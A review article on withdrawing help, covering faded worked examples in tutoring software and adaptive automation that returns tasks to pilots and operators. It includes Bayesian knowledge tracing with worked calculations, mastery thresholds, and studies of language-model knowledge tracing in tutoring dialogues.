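# Fading scaffolds and adaptive automation: assistance that hands work back to people

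## Two traditions of withdrawing help

Some tutoring software shows a learner less of each solution as the learner improves, and some automation hands a task back to an operator who would otherwise only watch. Education and human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together, developed these ways of withdrawing help largely separately. Educators want learners to manage alone, while human factors engineers want operators to stay involved.

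Suppose an algebra student has to solve 4(x + 2) = 20. The solution takes three steps: multiply out the bracket, subtract 8 from both sides, and divide by 4. In the first week, her software fills in all three steps for her to study, which teachers call a worked example. In the second week she does the division herself, in the third she also does the subtraction, and by the fourth she gets an equation with no steps filled in.

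Suppose a pilot is on a long cruise leg with an autopilot that holds altitude, heading and speed. An hour into the flight, the system passes control of altitude to him for ten minutes and then takes it back. He could already fly by hand, so he learns nothing new, but the ten minutes may keep him alert and maintain his manual flying skills.

In both cases a machine that could do the work stops doing it. The student's software is *fading* its help, reducing it according to a plan as she becomes able to do without it. The pilot's system is an example of *adaptive automation*, which changes how tasks are divided between person and machine during operation. The student eventually works without the software, while the pilot's task passes back and forth between him and the machine for as long as he flies.

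### Scaffolding

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the term *scaffolding* for help that lets a child reach "a goal which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". Their evidence was modest, coming from observations of one tutor teaching young children to assemble a wooden pyramid puzzle. Rogoff (1990), in *Apprenticeship in Thinking*, summarised the tutor's role as six functions, none of which is withdrawing help: getting the child interested, reducing the task to manageable steps, keeping the child working toward the goal, pointing out where an attempt differed from a correct one, controlling frustration, and demonstrating the task.

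Removing support was part of the scaffolding metaphor from the start, and later writers insisted on it. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) recalls being a doctoral student in Bruner's Oxford laboratory around 1975. He describes a structure that a parent puts up for the child and keeps only until the child can manage without it. It would seem strange for the parent to continue after that. He also complains that the word has since come to cover almost any practice that improves performance.

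Educators soon connected scaffolding with the *zone of proximal development*, an idea from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The zone is the distance between the problems a child can solve alone and those the child can solve with guidance from an adult or with more able peers. Two children who do equally well alone may have zones of different width, and Vygotsky thought the assisted level was the better guide for instruction. The zone also gives a reason for withdrawing help, because its lower edge rises as the child learns, and help the child needs now may be unnecessary a few months later.

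In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick points out that Wood and colleagues did not originally cite Vygotsky. He dates the merger of scaffolding with Vygotsky's ideas to 1978, when a selection of Vygotsky's writings appeared in English. Pea qualifies this slightly, noting that the Oxford group was already reading Vygotsky in those years.

Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen (2010), in *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction*, reviewed a decade of research and identified three key characteristics. *Contingency* means that help rises or falls with what the learner has just done. *Fading* means that help declines over time. *Transfer of responsibility* means that the learner takes over running the task. A design can have one of these without the others. Software that stops providing one more algebra step every Monday, regardless of the student's answers, fades without being contingent.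 A tutor who adjusts her hints after every answer for years, without reducing them overall, gives contingent help that never fades. A student may write out every step herself while the software still picks the method and checks the result, so she does the work without taking over responsibility for the task.

The reviewers found only a few studies of effectiveness. Those studies suggested that scaffolding works, but the reviewers thought the field had a serious measurement problem. In the best-known experiment, in 1978, David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested contingency, in which the tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. They taught 32 children a construction task in four groups of eight. The children taught contingently did far better than those who learned by demonstration, verbal instruction or a mixture of the two.

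Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds in a preregistered study, *What it takes to tutor*. They found no effect of contingent instruction on how well the children later performed alone. Their tutors followed the prescribed method about as accurately as the original ones (68.9% against 70%), so careless tutoring does not explain the difference. According to Hendrick, three of the four groups did about as well as their counterparts in 1978, and only the original contingent group stands out. That group had only eight children, so its result looks a good deal like chance. Smit suggested to Hendrick that three-year-olds may not sustain the attention the method requires, so the result could differ with older learners.

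Still, the simple rule of "more help after failure, less after success" has lost its main experimental support. The replication did not test fading, since it did not compare gradual with abrupt withdrawal of help.

### Adaptive automation

Aviation researchers also arrived at the idea of withdrawing help, but they started with operators who were already competent and had less to do because of automation.

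*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, defines automation as a device that does, fully or partially, something the pilot used to do. Because the device may do only part of the job, engineers speak of *levels of automation*, which range from full manual control to a machine that does everything, including the monitoring, out of the pilot's sight. McDaniel's 1988 scale has ten levels. At level 6, the machine displays the action it is about to take and waits for the pilot's consent. At level 9, it carries out a series of actions that the pilot can watch but cannot change.

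The tutors in the 1978 experiment used a similar scale of help, from general encouragement at the lowest level to physical demonstration at the highest. Hendrick doubts that help can be ranked on a single scale, because a tutor who dictates every move in words may control a child more than one who points to the right pieces. The same doubt could apply to levels of automation in a cockpit.

Designers of conventional, or static, automation choose a fixed level for each function. Adaptive automation moves along the scale during flight, and a *return to manual control* is a move to the bottom of the scale for one function. When the person rather than the system makes the change, it is usually called *adaptable automation*. A pilot who switches off the autopilot to practise does this, and Parasuraman and colleagues report that most pilots of highly automated aircraft often fly by hand because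 they fear losing their basic skills.

The engineer William Rouse proposed adaptive automation in 1976, and the next year described a scheme for allocating tasks according to the operator's moment-to-moment workload. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments on the idea in 1974–75 "ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", and that by 1987 they were positive, if still conservative. The main argument for the idea was workload. A fighter pilot may need help with a function at one moment and not at the next, and automation set for an average pilot wastes the spare capacity of a good one.

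Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about process plants, is the classic statement of the argument about skill. She starts from the point that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

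After a long time monitoring an automated process, a once-experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one, because physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing to either side of the target. The monitoring operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. His knowledge of the plant is harder to recall, since people retrieve most easily what they use often, and he has no current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get the feel of what the plant is doing.

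Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge writes that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

One of her remedies is a period of hands-on control in each shift, with simulator practice as the fallback for anyone who dismisses that idea. The suggestion is very similar to the pilot's ten minutes. She did not say how long the period should be, and she argued from earlier studies rather than a trial of her own. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which later generations of operators would never acquire. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems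 may need the greatest investment in training because operators seldom have to intervene.

By 1992, researchers had given both workload and skill as reasons for adaptive automation. Parasuraman and colleagues, who do not cite Bainbridge, list the benefits that earlier authors had claimed for it: regulating workload and vigilance, keeping people involved in the task, and maintaining their skills. They report that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit, and that design guidance rested largely on what they call "armchair" analysis. They treat regulating workload as the primary purpose, and devote much of the report to what should trigger a change, such as a mission event or a reading of the pilot's mental load. They mention long-term skill mainly as something designers should examine, so the claim that adaptive automation preserves skill was still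 a hope when it entered this literature.

### One direction or two

Fading usually reduces help over time. The student's software may restore a step after a bad week, but the design has succeeded when the student no longer needs it. Adaptive automation has no such end point, and pilots are not expected to eventually do without the autopilot.

A tutor therefore has to estimate whether a learner has acquired a skill, and skill changes fairly slowly. The cockpit system in the 1992 report has to track workload, which can change in seconds. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that the system should adapt to workload rather than to performance as such, so pilots get help when they are busy and lose it when things are quiet, however skilled they are.

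If the machine takes over a function when the workload peaks and returns it when the load is moderate, the operator practises mainly in easier conditions. But the operator Bainbridge describes needs his skill in abnormal conditions. A system that returns work to balance load may therefore give the operator the wrong kind of practice for emergencies in which he has to take over, even if it gives him plenty.

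An operator can also be a learner. One who has never run the plant by hand has no manual skill to maintain, so a period of manual control would have to teach it. Parasuraman and colleagues saw this connection and hoped that a single principle might govern both the automation and the training of its users. The obvious candidate was adaptive training, which is closely related to fading. The trainee starts with an easy, slow version of a task, and the task gets harder as performance improves.

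A 1978 review by Lintern and Gopher found little support for the method. In 1989 Mané, Adams and Donchin tested it on Space Fortress, a complex task of perception and motor control. Trainees who first practised important parts of the task separately learned more effectively than those whose time pressure rose as they improved. People who had trained at the slow speed found it hard to adjust to the fast version. One explanation Parasuraman and colleagues offer is that the parts of the task relate to each other differently at the two speeds. Easing a task can change it, so a designer who fades help has to check that learners are mastering the same task they will face without support.

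Researchers in both traditions criticize help that never changes. In aviation, they criticized static automation. In education, dos Santos and Birdwell (2025), in *The Unspoken Crisis of Learning*, criticize the constant availability of AI systems, which they describe as permanent scaffolding. They coin the term "Zone of No Development" for a state in which continuous assistance replaces effort, and they propose a phase of coursework in which students must put AI tools away. Their position paper offers no data on whether students reach that state.

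### Three outcomes that can diverge

Arguments for withdrawing help tend to conflate three outcomes that should be measured separately. *Performance with help* is how well the task gets done while the assistance is on, such as the student's score on partly completed problems or the accuracy of the flight path under autopilot. *Attention to the automation* is whether, and how quickly, the person notices that the machine has failed or made a mistake. *Unassisted performance* is how well the person does the task without help.

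An automatic altitude hold improved pilots' performance but reduced their attention in a helicopter simulation by Bortolussi and Vidulich, one of the few early experiments that Parasuraman and colleagues could find. Pilots reported low workload with the altitude hold, but they were significantly slower to respond to unexpected events while hovering. Measuring only how well they flew would have missed this drawback.

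Other early studies of attention reached conflicting results. Wickens and Kessel (1981) found that people who watched a tracking task, in which someone or something must keep a moving signal on target, detected failures more slowly than people who controlled it. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) found the reverse when the task was to assign customers to queues. Participants spotted wrong assignments better when they believed a computer had made them. However, the "computer's" assignments were a replay of each participant's own earlier work, so participants may have benefited from seeing the difficult errors a second time. Parasuraman and colleagues thought automation might impair monitoring only in continuous tracking tasks.

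These experiments don't show whether a skill lasts. Noticing a fault and controlling a plant by hand are separate skills, so an operator who notices a fault at once can still make the plant oscillate because his timing has deteriorated. Similarly, a ten-minute manual spell might improve a pilot's attention for the rest of the flight without improving his flying a year later. The "maintenance of skill levels" on the 1992 list is a claim about unassisted performance. To test it, researchers would have to switch the automation off after months of regular manual spells and compare those pilots with others who had none.

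## Judging when a person needs less help

After each problem, tutoring software has to decide whether to fill in fewer steps on the next one. Properly testing what the learner can do alone would mean switching the help off, and no one can do that after every problem. The software therefore estimates her unassisted ability from the work she has just done, much of which it helped with.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

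The best-known way to make this estimate is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in the mid-1990s. The Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics programs for schools, use it to choose problems. The method assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it. Because the software cannot observe this directly, it estimates the probability that the learner has each skill and updates it after every answer. Solving 4(x + 2) = 20 might involve three skills (multiplying out a bracket, subtracting from both sides, dividing), each with its own probability. The software could then stop doing the division for the learner well before it stops multiplying out the bracket.

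*FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which presents a dataset for research on knowledge tracing, lists the method's four parameters:

- *Initial knowledge* is the probability that the learner has the skill before any practice.
- *Learning* (T) is the probability that a learner who lacks the skill acquires it during one attempt.
- *Slip* (S) is the probability that a learner who has the skill answers wrongly anyway.
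- *Guess* (G) is the probability that a learner who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway.

Developers usually fit these numbers to the records of earlier students. Let P be the current probability that the learner has the skill. After a right answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(given a right answer) = P(1 − S) / [P(1 − S) + (1 − P)G]

The numerator is the chance that she has the skill and did not slip. The denominator adds the chance that she lacks the skill and guessed. After a wrong answer, the competing explanations are a slip and a real gap in knowledge:

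P(given a wrong answer) = PS / [PS + (1 − P)(1 − G)]

In both cases the software then allows for the chance that she learned something from the attempt:

new P = P(given the answer) + [1 − P(given the answer)] × T

Suppose a skill has initial knowledge 0.3, learning 0.1, slip 0.1 and guess 0.2. The probability that a learner gets the first problem right is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and 0.27 of that comes from learners who have the skill. If she gets it right, the estimated probability that she has the skill rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. Adding the chance that she learned it on this problem raises the estimate to 0.69. The table shows how the estimate changes over three right answers and then a wrong one.

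| Answer | Estimate before | Given the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Right | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wrong | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Designers set a *mastery threshold*, often 0.95, above which the software treats the skill as learned. She crosses it with her third right answer. Her mistake on the fourth problem drops the estimate back below the threshold, and one more right answer raises it to 0.98. The same mistake lowers the estimate more if it comes earlier. If she gets the third problem wrong, the estimate falls from 0.92 to 0.63, and she needs two more right answers to pass the threshold.

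With these parameters, a right answer multiplies the odds that she has the skill by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, and a wrong answer divides them by 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. Before the allowance for learning, a wrong answer therefore lowers the odds by a larger factor than a right answer raises them.

The standard version does not model forgetting, though later variants do. A wrong answer lowers the estimate only because it suggests that the learner never had the skill, and if she stops practising for six months the estimate does not change. That is tolerable for a two-week unit on equations, but it would be a serious flaw in a system meant to track Bainbridge's out-of-practice operators.

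### Quicker and richer signals

Knowledge tracing needs several answers for each skill, and the learner may get the wrong amount of help while it collects them. *Rapid dynamic assessment of expertise to improve the efficiency of adaptive e-learning* (Kalyuga and Sweller, 2005) presents a faster check, in which the learner sees a problem briefly and gives only the first step she would take towards solving it.

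Kalyuga and Sweller scored learners by how far along the solution their first step fell. Given 4(x + 2) = 20, a beginner would probably write 4x + 8 = 20, while someone with more practice, who no longer needs to work through every step, might write 4x = 12 or just x = 3. They also asked learners to rate their mental effort and divided performance by that rating, so a learner who struggled but succeeded ranked below one who found the problem easy. They used this combined measure to adapt a tutor's worked examples to the learner, with positive results.

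This check is quick, and the learner does it without help. But a good first step is weak evidence that she can do the harder steps that may follow. The effort rating also depends on how accurately she judges her own effort.

A right answer can also hide poor understanding. In the geometry version of the Cognitive Tutor, students enter both the size of an angle and the principle that justifies it. A student who guesses from the diagram that two angles are equal may get the number right and the reason wrong. In *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues describe a version that fades worked steps according to each student's performance on both answers and reasons. The usual tutor has students pick the reason from a menu, but the team expected explanations in students' own words to be more useful. A menu is itself a form of help,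 since recognising a principle is easier than recalling it.

A system can also decide how much help to give based on how much the person needed before. Shareghi Najar, Mitrovic and McLaren did this in *Examples and Tutored Problems* (2015) with SQL-Tutor, a program that teaches students to write database queries. For one group, an *assistance score*, which records how much help a student needed on the previous problem, determined whether the next task was a worked example, a faded example with one or two steps left to complete, or a whole problem. The other group alternated between worked examples and tutored problems in a fixed order.

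The adaptive group learned significantly more. The same researchers later reported that the benefit differed by level, with novices learning faster and advanced students learning more than their counterparts in the comparison group.

The experiment is good evidence for the whole adaptive package but weaker evidence for the score itself. Only the adaptive group had faded examples, and its overall mix of examples and problems may have differed too. A third group with the same mix of tasks, assigned regardless of score, would have shown how much the score contributed. The score also depends mostly on recent work, so one careless request for help can change the next task, whereas knowledge tracing would weigh that request against all the student's earlier answers.

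### Why success with help is weak evidence

The basic form of knowledge tracing records only whether an answer is right or wrong, so it cannot distinguish an answer given alone from one given after a hint. Suppose that, without a hint, students who have a skill answer correctly 90% of the time and students who lack it answer correctly 20% of the time. A right answer then multiplies the odds that a student has the skill by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. If a hint tells students to divide both sides by 4, those who lack the skill might answer correctly 70% of the time. A right answer would then multiply the odds by only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3.

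From the same starting point, three right answers after such hints raise the estimate to 0.64 instead of 0.98, and part of that rise comes from the assumed learning rate. About six successes with hints provide as much evidence as one success without them.

The 70% is invented for illustration, but the same reasoning applies to any effective help. The better the help, the more often people without the skill succeed, and the weaker each success is as evidence of skill. If people without the skill succeed as often as people with it, a right answer is no evidence of skill. An autopilot holding altitude is close to this extreme, because the aircraft flies much the same path whoever is in the seat. Vygotsky's point about two children who do equally well alone also applies in reverse, since two students who do equally well with help may do very differently without it.

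Cognitive Tutors guard against the most obvious form of this error by scoring only the first attempt at each step and counting a hint request before that attempt as a wrong answer. A student therefore cannot reach mastery by clicking through hints until the answer appears.

The rule is crude, though, because it gives the same mark to a student who knew the step but wanted reassurance as to one who had no idea. With the parameters above, either student's estimated odds of knowing the skill fall by a factor of eight. The rule also misses help the student didn't request. A student who has just studied a worked example may copy its steps with new numbers, and the software will count her answer as full evidence of the skill.

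A system that withdraws help needs to occasionally give the learner problems to solve unaided. Kalyuga and Sweller's first-step check suits this because it takes little time. A problem given straight after a worked example mostly tests whether the learner remembers the example, so some delay is useful. The problems should also match the task the learner will eventually do alone, including its speed, as the Space Fortress experiment suggests.

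A return to manual control could serve as a probe for operators, though one timed by workload would mostly test them in easy conditions.

### Too early or too late

If help ends too early, the learner faces a problem she cannot yet solve and may spend her attention on unproductive searching. If it stays too long, she reads steps she already knows instead of practicing them herself. Experiments have found that worked examples stop helping learners who already know the material, and can even slow them down.

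Researchers call the choice between giving a learner more help and giving less the *assistance dilemma*. In a piece for the OECD, Kenneth Koedinger writes that more help reduces the load on a learner's attention, while less help creates useful difficulty. *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, by Pavlik and Koedinger, proposes models that would adjust the amount of help for each student and skill as learning proceeds.

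Any mastery threshold implies a judgement about the relative harm of withdrawing help too early and too late, even if its designer never made one explicitly. Suppose withdrawing help too early causes a loss E, helping with one more problem unnecessarily causes a loss L, and P is the probability that the person has mastered the skill. Withdrawing help is better when its expected loss, (1 − P)E, is smaller than the expected loss from waiting, PL, which happens when P exceeds E / (E + L). A threshold of 0.95 therefore makes sense if withdrawing help too early is 19 times as bad as helping with one problem unnecessarily, and a threshold of 0.8 makes sense if it is four times as bad.

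A mastery threshold of 0.95 implies that withdrawing help too early is 19 times as bad as keeping it too long. That ratio seems high for a student who can get help again on the next equation, but it may be too low for a trainee nurse about to calculate drug doses alone. Knowledge tracing doesn't determine the ratio, so a designer who adopts 0.95 because other tutors use it is relying on someone else's judgement.

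With the example parameters, a student who had the skill from the start has a 27% chance of slipping at least once in three problems, in which case the software holds her back for more practice. A student who lacks the skill and does not acquire it has only a 0.8% chance of guessing all three correctly. A strict threshold is therefore much more likely to withdraw help too late than too early, but only if the guess rate is right. If help that the software fails to count raises the guess rate to 70%, the student without the skill passes after three problems 34% of the time.

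Withdrawing help too early is easier to notice than withdrawing it too late. A learner who loses help too early soon gives wrong answers, and the software can restore the help if it keeps setting problems on that skill after declaring it mastered. When help continues too long, the learner has a long run of successes, which looks exactly like good teaching. A developer who tunes a system on its own records will therefore tend to find early withdrawals and miss late ones, unless the system also tests learners without help.

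### Knowledge tracing in conversation

Before knowledge tracing can be applied to a conversation with a tutor, a person or program has to work out which skills each exchange involved and whether the student's reply was correct, because the conversation is not already divided into problems marked right or wrong.

Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, used the language model GPT-4o to label whether students' replies were correct. Mathematics teachers who checked a sample gave these labels an average score of 0.93 out of 1. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1, to predict from the conversation so far whether each student's next reply would be correct, a method they called LLMKT. They gave GPT-4o the whole conversation when it labelled each exchange, so the procedure could not run live in the form they tested.

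Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, addressed the problem of hints more directly. Their model estimates the student's ability (θ) and the difficulty of the tutor's next question (d) separately, and predicts a right answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − d)])

where α sets how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty matters. The formula comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests. A hint lowers d, so a right answer after a hint should raise the estimate of ability by less.

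The table gives each method's accuracy and its AUC, which is the probability, as a percentage, that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking would give an AUC of 50.

| Study | Conversations | Method | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlatos and colleagues | Students with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor | Bayesian knowledge tracing | 51.0 | 52.5 |
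| Scarlatos and colleagues | Students with Khanmigo | LLMKT | 58.0 | 65.8 |
| Scarlatos and colleagues | Simulated students with human tutors | LLMKT | 68.4 | 76.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | Students with tutors on the Eedi mathematics platform | Ability and difficulty | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulated students with human tutors | Ability and difficulty | 68.8 | 76.6 |

With real students, these are poor grounds for withdrawing help. On the Khanmigo conversations, always predicting the more common outcome gives 57.8% accuracy. LLMKT did almost no better, although its AUC shows that it picked up some information. The dataset has only 153 conversations, with four or five labelled exchanges in each. The higher scores come from conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the student, and Scarlatos and colleagues doubt that simulated students behave like real ones. On the Eedi conversations,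 separating difficulty from ability improved accuracy over LLMKT by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Separating ability from difficulty gives teachers an estimate they can inspect, but what they find is not always reassuring. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues present, the tutor broke a question about a bar diagram into simpler parts, and the estimated difficulty fell from 0.671 to 0.360. The student got four of the five labelled questions wrong, yet her estimated ability rose from 0.224 to 0.628 over the same exchanges. The researchers interpret this as gradual learning through guidance, and they count smooth, rising curves in the model's favour. But the model could equally be raising its estimate as a conversation goes on, whatever the student says. Software that reduced help based on this estimate would be doing so while the student was still getting most questions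 wrong.

Both teams also tested their methods on the student's next reply in the same conversation, when the student still had help. A method could predict that reply perfectly and still be wrong about what the student can do alone the next day.

Where a record of scored answers exists, small specialised models have predicted students' answers better than general language models. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, compared the two on 40 answers from each of 1,600 students. The specialised models were right 71.8% to 72.8% of the time. Language models that were simply given the student's history in a prompt were right 33.5% to 66.5% of the time, and a baseline that ignored who was answering also reached 66.5%. The lowest score came from a very small language model that often failed to answer in the required format.

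Training mattered more than the type of model, since a small language model adapted to the task reached 71.0%. The general models compared, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were small and inexpensive, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems. Knowing a student's history helps, but a single answer remains hard to predict, because even the best specialised model beat the baseline by only about six percentage points.

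Many language-model tutors don't estimate the learner's state. *DeepTutor* (2026) notes that they often put less emphasis on explicit learner models than older tutoring software did. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of language-model tutoring and found an explicit model of the learner's state in only 20. In 14 of those, the tutor used that model to choose what to do next. Only nine studies combined such a model, actions based on it, an explicit teaching policy and some measure of the outcome. The survey counted these studies even if the outcome did not feed back into the next estimate.

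## Removing solution steps one at a time

Researchers have tested the form of fading in the algebra student's software more than any other. It starts with a complete worked example and leaves out more steps each time until the student solves a whole problem herself. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier proposed this sequence in the early 2000s in *From Example Study to Problem Solving*. They objected that existing ways of combining examples with problems were static and gave learners no gradual route from one to the other.

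A designer who fades a solution has to decide which step to remove first. *Backward fading* starts by removing the last step, and *forward fading* starts by removing the first. The table shows both orders for four equations like the ones the algebra student has been practising. A dash marks a line she has to write herself.

| Stage | Problem | Lines shown, backward fading | Lines shown, forward fading |
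|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4(x + 2) = 20 | 4x + 8 = 20; 4x = 12; x = 3 | 4x + 8 = 20; 4x = 12; x = 3 |
| 2 | 3(x + 5) = 27 | 3x + 15 = 27; 3x = 12; – | –; 3x = 12; x = 4 |
| 3 | 5(x + 1) = 35 | 5x + 5 = 35; –; – | –; –; x = 6 |
| 4 | 2(x + 6) = 26 | –; –; – | –; –; – |

With backward fading, the student's first task is to divide 12 by 3, and the two lines above show the earlier steps. With forward fading, she has to multiply out a bracket first. She can check her work against the lines below the gap, but she can also work backward from 3x = 12 to fill in the missing line without multiplying out the bracket. Software can prevent this by hiding the later lines until she has answered.

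Early experiments by Renkl's group favoured backward fading. But the two orders are hard to compare because the order also determines how much practice each step gets. Over the four stages above, a student on the backward schedule divides three times, subtracts twice and multiplies out a bracket once. On the forward schedule, she divides once, subtracts twice and multiplies out a bracket three times. If multiplying out is the hardest step, backward fading gives her the least practice at it, unless she stays at stage 4 for several problems. A tutor that estimates each skill separately, as knowledge tracing does, could instead remove whichever step she has mastered.

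### Why beginners need solved steps and later don't

The usual explanation comes from *cognitive load theory*, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. As *Using worked examples for ill structured learning content* (2023) explains, learners who have just met a rule understand it too poorly to rely on it when solving problems. Their work at that stage is slow, full of errors and often overwhelming. A beginner given 2(x + 6) = 26 might subtract 6 from both sides, get stuck, and try something else. Keeping track of these attempts takes attention she needs to understand why the bracket has to go first. When the lines of the solution are filled in for her, she can focus on why each one follows from the last.

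Renkl and Atkinson (2003), in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*, argue that the material becomes less demanding as a learner's skill grows, which leaves room for more problem solving. After a few dozen equations, multiplying out a bracket is one familiar move, and a student can plan the next step while doing it.

Help that aids a novice can hinder someone more advanced, which Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named the *expertise reversal effect* in 2003. As a learner improves, the solved lines eventually start to hinder her, because she misses out on practice and has to reconcile each line with her own method.

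Cognitive load theory predicts that the right speed of fading depends on how much the learner already knows. A 2007 experiment on introductory engineering material supports this. Learners with little prior knowledge retained more when steps were removed slowly, while those who knew more did better with fast fading or an immediate switch to whole problems.

### Fading or a sudden switch

The simplest alternative to fading is to pair each worked example with a complete problem. The student studies one solved equation, solves another alone, and repeats. By 2003, experiments had shown that fading reliably improved performance more than these pairs did on *near transfer* (new problems with the same structure as the ones practised), but not reliably on *far transfer* (problems that apply the same principle in an unfamiliar form).

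One possible reason is that a student can fill in a missing line by copying the pattern of the previous example. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003), in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, therefore combined fading with a question about which principle each solved step illustrated. Their students, who were learning to solve probability problems, picked the principle from a list and then saw the correct choice. For the first equation above, the equivalent question would be which rule turns 4(x + 2) into 4x + 8.

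In two experiments, one with college students and one with high-school students, the combination produced medium to large effects on both near and far transfer without taking more time. Researchers usually express such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The college experiment also varied fading and questioning separately. Each improved scores, and combining them added nothing beyond their separate effects, so fading accounts for only part of the combined result. The questions depend on each step having a principle that a student can name, which is true of probability and algebra but much less so of writing an essay.

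### Adding faded examples to a tutor

Critics objected that researchers had mostly compared worked examples with unsupported problem solving, a weak alternative. A Cognitive Tutor is a tougher comparison because it gives students feedback and hints as they solve problems. Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues (2009), in *The worked-example effect*, compared the standard geometry tutor with a version that began with solved steps and gradually removed them. Both groups had to give a geometrical reason for every step, so they differed only in whether the tutor filled in the numbers.

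In their first experiment, with 50 students in Freiburg, Germany, students with faded examples learned about as well as the other group in less time. In the second, with 30 students, those with faded examples again needed less time and also understood the concepts better, but they did no better on procedural problems. The team had given more detailed instructions the second time because German students were unfamiliar with the software.

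The time savings were large. The conceptual gain was also fairly large, at about 0.7, but it was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction.

These two experiments belong to a longer series. The table lists six experiments that Renkl and colleagues ran in 2006 and 2007, all comparing faded examples with ordinary problem solving in the geometry tutor. The d values for the two 2006 Freiburg experiments are converted from the reported correlations.

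| Experiment | Students | Effect of faded examples on learning | Effect on learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg laboratory, March 2006 | 50 | None found | Shorter (d about 0.9) |
| Freiburg laboratory, April 2006 | 30 | Better conceptual understanding (d about 0.7) | Shorter (d about 1.2) |
| Pennsylvania laboratory, autumn 2006 | 45 | None found | None found |
| Pennsylvania classroom, early 2007 | 51 | Better on a delayed test with adaptive fading (d = 0.96) | None found |
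| Freiburg laboratory, March 2007 | 57 | Better on both tests with adaptive fading (d = 0.49 and 0.59) | Not reported |
| Pennsylvania laboratory, April 2007 | 62 | None found | None found |

The two Pennsylvania laboratory experiments found no effect, and they do not appear in the 2009 paper or the later paper on adaptive fading. Of the five experiments that reported learning time, only the two in Freiburg found that fading reduced it.

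The samples were so small that failing to find an effect is only weak evidence against one. With about 22 students in each group, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations only a little more than a third of the time. Small experiments that do reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect. The time saving looks real for the Freiburg students, but these results aren't enough to promise the same saving at another school.

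Where faded examples do save time, the reason may be simpler than cognitive load. Salden, Koedinger and colleagues (2010), in *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, suggest that examples may just be a faster way to give novices the information they generalise from. In the standard tutor, a student who doesn't know a step has to make a mistake or ask for a hint before she sees how to do it, whereas an example shows her at once.

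In another classroom experiment, students still solved problems, but Renkl and colleagues replaced the tutor's series of text hints with a worked example. The change did not improve learning or save time among the 104 students. That fits the speed-based explanation, since students in both versions received the information only after getting stuck.

### Fixed and adaptive fading

*Fixed fading* removes steps on the same schedule for everyone, while *adaptive fading* removes a step when a student's work suggests that she is ready. Ron Salden led two experiments, published together in 2010, that compared both methods with the standard tutor without examples.

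In adaptive fading, while the tutor is filling in the answers, it has no answers from the student to assess, so the team used her explanations instead. For example, if two angles are complementary and one is 60 degrees, the tutor shows that the other is 30 degrees and prompts the student for the reason. She types "complementary angles" or picks it from a glossary. When her explanations show that she understands a principle, the tutor stops filling in the numbers in steps that use it.

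*Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* (Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues, 2011) describes the laboratory experiment in detail. The researchers randomly divided 57 German students in grades 9 and 10 into three groups of 19. Each student worked through 15 problems covering four geometry principles. The first eight problems used one principle each, and the other seven combined principles. Students then took a test on paper, and again a week later. Half the questions resembled the practice problems, and the rest applied the same principles in new settings, such as a sailor steering by the Southern Cross.

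The adaptive group scored higher than the other two groups combined, by 0.49 immediately and 0.59 a week later. The immediate difference is significant only on a one-tailed test. Renkl and colleagues report somewhat stronger statistics for the same comparisons, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

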